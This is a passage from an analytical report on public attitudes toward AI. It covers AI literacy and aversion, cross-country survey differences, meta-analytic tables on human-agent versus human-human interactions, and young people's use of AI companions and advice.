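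If this is right, the pattern should disappear for jobs that don't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, people with lower scores were more favourable to AI for jobs such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while people with higher scores were more favourable to it for jobs such as checking the outlet's sources.

The conflict with Mathur and colleagues could come from the difference between feeling knowledgeable and being knowledgeable. The study of online workers offers some evidence for this, because it also asked participants how ready they were to adopt new technology. Those who rated themselves readier tended to score higher on the knowledge test (a correlation of 0.27). Yet readier people tended to use AI more, while people with higher test scores tended to use it less. However, readiness for technology isn't the same as self-rated AI literacy. A direct test would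 give the same people both the seven statements and the knowledge test, then ask about the same services.

Differences between the services could also explain part of the conflict. Detecting a fall doesn't seem to need human qualities, so the theory predicts that knowledgeable people would favour the fall alert. But it predicts the opposite for an agent that recognises a patient's distress, and the published averages combine the two services.

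Other explanations for the conflict between the two studies are weaker. Both teams recruited people through Prolific, so the recruitment site can't explain it. Mathur and colleagues told everyone to assume that AI performed as well as a human, but this should have made it easier to find that knowledgeable people are less receptive, because Tully and colleagues found that this pattern became stronger once they accounted for how capable and frightening people thought AI was.

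The difference between the measures is therefore the most likely explanation. If so, a company that tests its product on people who feel confident with AI may overestimate demand. Tully and colleagues also warn that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing, but they measured people's knowledge without trying to change it. A course on AI might have a different effect, especially if it taught people to use AI for something they needed.

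### Differences between countries

Tully and colleagues' cross-country study used an Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults in 28 countries from late 2021. The survey asked whether people agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their life easier. Average agreement ranged from 37% to 80% across countries.

The researchers compared 27 of these countries on an index of AI talent, which combines AI-related jobs, programming activity and coursework. When one country had twice the talent score of another, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower on average, or about 4 points lower after they accounted for income, education and life expectancy. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also found that aversion to AI was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

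These comparisons between countries don't show that individuals like AI because they know little about it. The talent index largely reflects specialists, who are a small minority of any national sample. People in countries with good hospitals and schools may need AI less, and people in some countries may agree more readily with survey statements of any kind.

Young people's use of AI also varies between countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 20% used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Japan and Italy are rich too, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Ratings of AI companions varied even more. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated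 the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

These are all differences in how much people like or use AI overall. A health ministry deciding what to introduce also needs to know whether its citizens would rank uses of AI in the same order as people elsewhere. The Ipsos questions can't show this because they were about AI products in general. British and American polls both find little support for AI therapy, but the two countries are similar in many ways. A better test would have people in Brazil, Japan and Poland rank the same list of uses. If people in every country preferred an AI fall alarm to an AI therapist, the ministry could use foreign surveys to decide which to try first, but it would still need a local survey to predict how many people would want it.

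### Is aversion to AI shrinking?

Zehnle and colleagues grouped the experiments in their meta-analysis by period. Negative numbers mean that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans.

| Period | All responses | Judgements, e.g. of competence | Emotions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
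| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent experiments, people rated AI about as favourably as humans on matters such as performance, but their emotional reactions to AI were still slightly worse. The earliest period contains only 14 of the 440 effect sizes, so its figures are unreliable. The most recent studies date from 2023, so the table provides little evidence about reactions to current AI. Researchers also studied different tasks in different years, which could explain part of the trend.

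Some American polls, such as the Ohio State polls on AI in healthcare, have recently moved the other way. But the polls measure whether people want AI in their care at all, while the experiments compare an AI with a human doing the same task. Someone may come to believe that software reads scans as well as a radiologist and still want less of it in her hospital, perhaps because she fears that staff will lose their jobs.

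Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion is smaller in more realistic studies, but the evidence is mixed for individual features of realism.

| Feature of the study | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured actual behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Gave participants an incentive to answer truthfully | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Took place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Presented the AI through more than text | −0.26 | −0.20 |

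Studies with two of these features found less aversion and studies with the other two found slightly more, but all four differences are small enough to be due to chance. Aversion may shrink only when a study combines several of the features, but the separate comparisons give little reason to expect people who object to an AI in a survey to accept it in real life.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* found that people's preference for AI was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour. If the difference for behaviour in the table is also real, people overstate their preferences both for and against AI. This is plausible because habit and convenience also affect what people do. A manager who thinks software predicts sales better than her colleagues may still ask one of them at lunch, and a customer who says he hates chatbots may use one when the call centre is closed.

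### Working with an agent and with a person

Some experiments compare how people respond to an agent and to a human partner who does the job equally well. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 468 effect sizes from 146 such studies. They analysed 23 kinds of response, 14 of which appear below. The effect size is Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Negative numbers mean lower scores with agents than with humans.

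| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Acting morally or feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
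| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Sensing a real social partner | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Enjoying the interaction | −0.18 | −0.69 to 0.32 |
| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Relying on the partner in practice | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Performing the task well | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Being satisfied with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
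| Wanting to interact again | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |

Only the first seven of the 14 differences are statistically significant. For some responses, such as reliance in practice, the interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a small difference. The interval for enjoyment is so wide that people could have enjoyed the agent much less or somewhat more.

People seem to work with an agent much as they would with a person, but they judge it less favorably. They saw agents as less competent even though the agents performed equally well. They also shared less with agents, for example when dividing money, which may be sensible since a machine has no use for it. They held agents less responsible too, which fits the worry that nobody will answer for an AI's serious mistakes.

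People can form a worse impression of AI agents when they imagine an interaction than when they have one. Zhou and colleagues compared ratings of agents and humans on qualities such as empathy and rapport. Agents scored 0.71 lower than humans in the five studies where people imagined the interaction, but the twelve studies of real-time interactions showed no detectable difference (0.08). Respondents in ordinary surveys may therefore expect agents to be colder than they would find them in use.

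But the studies also measured different qualities. Agents did worst, at −0.87, in three studies that asked whether the partner put the customer's needs first. People may doubt that a bot does this, even after a pleasant conversation, because they suspect companies use bots to save money.

People liked agents much less than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but not detectably less when they looked the same (−0.06). So people may react more to an agent's appearance than to knowing that it is a machine. But in online experiments by Castelo and colleagues, customers gave lower ratings when they merely believed they were chatting with a bot.

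Zhou and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with agents than with humans when the two sides were opponents (0.49). This may be because losing to a machine is less humiliating, or because people feel freer to bargain hard with it.

These results don't show that people would choose an agent. Researchers typically chose the partner, and a participant who was satisfied with a chatbot in a laboratory might still ask for a nurse at her clinic. Most studies also covered a single meeting, and none used generative AI. Current chatbots may seem more competent and likeable than these older agents, though daily users also have more chances to notice mistakes.

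### Using AI without approving of it

Few Americans told YouGov they would be comfortable with an AI therapist. Yet 68% of the young people in the Gallup survey had asked AI for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion, according to Gault.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The Gallup respondents were aged 15 to 22 and came from 16 countries, while YouGov polled American adults. "Advice" can also mean help choosing a phone, which is very different from therapy for depression. News reports about American children can also be hard to interpret. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a combined figure of four in five teenagers for schoolwork and emotional support. When Pew Research Center asked about emotional support separately, a small minority of teenagers had used chatbots for it.

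Even young people who ask AI about serious problems don't necessarily approve of AI therapy, because use can also depend on price and access. Suppose a student with panic attacks thinks a therapist would help her much more than a chatbot, but the therapist charges $150 a session and has a two-month waiting list, while the chatbot is free and available tonight. She uses the chatbot, and she can still honestly tell a pollster that therapists should be human. If her college then opened a free counselling service, she might stop using the chatbot without changing her opinion of it.

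Some young people may ask chatbots about their problems because they lack anything better. Researchers could test how common this is by offering free counselling to a random half of young people who use chatbots this way. If the offer greatly reduced their chatbot use, many had probably lacked a better option. If it made little difference, they may prefer the chatbot, or at least find it more convenient.

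In a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). This is an easy standard to meet, because nearly everyone has a relative they wouldn't confide in.

The Gallup survey asked young people to rate their AI companionship, and in most countries a medium rating was more common than a high or low one. Many evidently use a companion without much enthusiasm. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI because nobody else is available, but the survey can't rule out that AI companions make people lonelier.

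Having no close friends can't explain most of this use. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if the other 7% all had AI companions, about four in five companion users would still have a close friend. They may turn to an AI companion when a friend is asleep or when they need advice about that friend.
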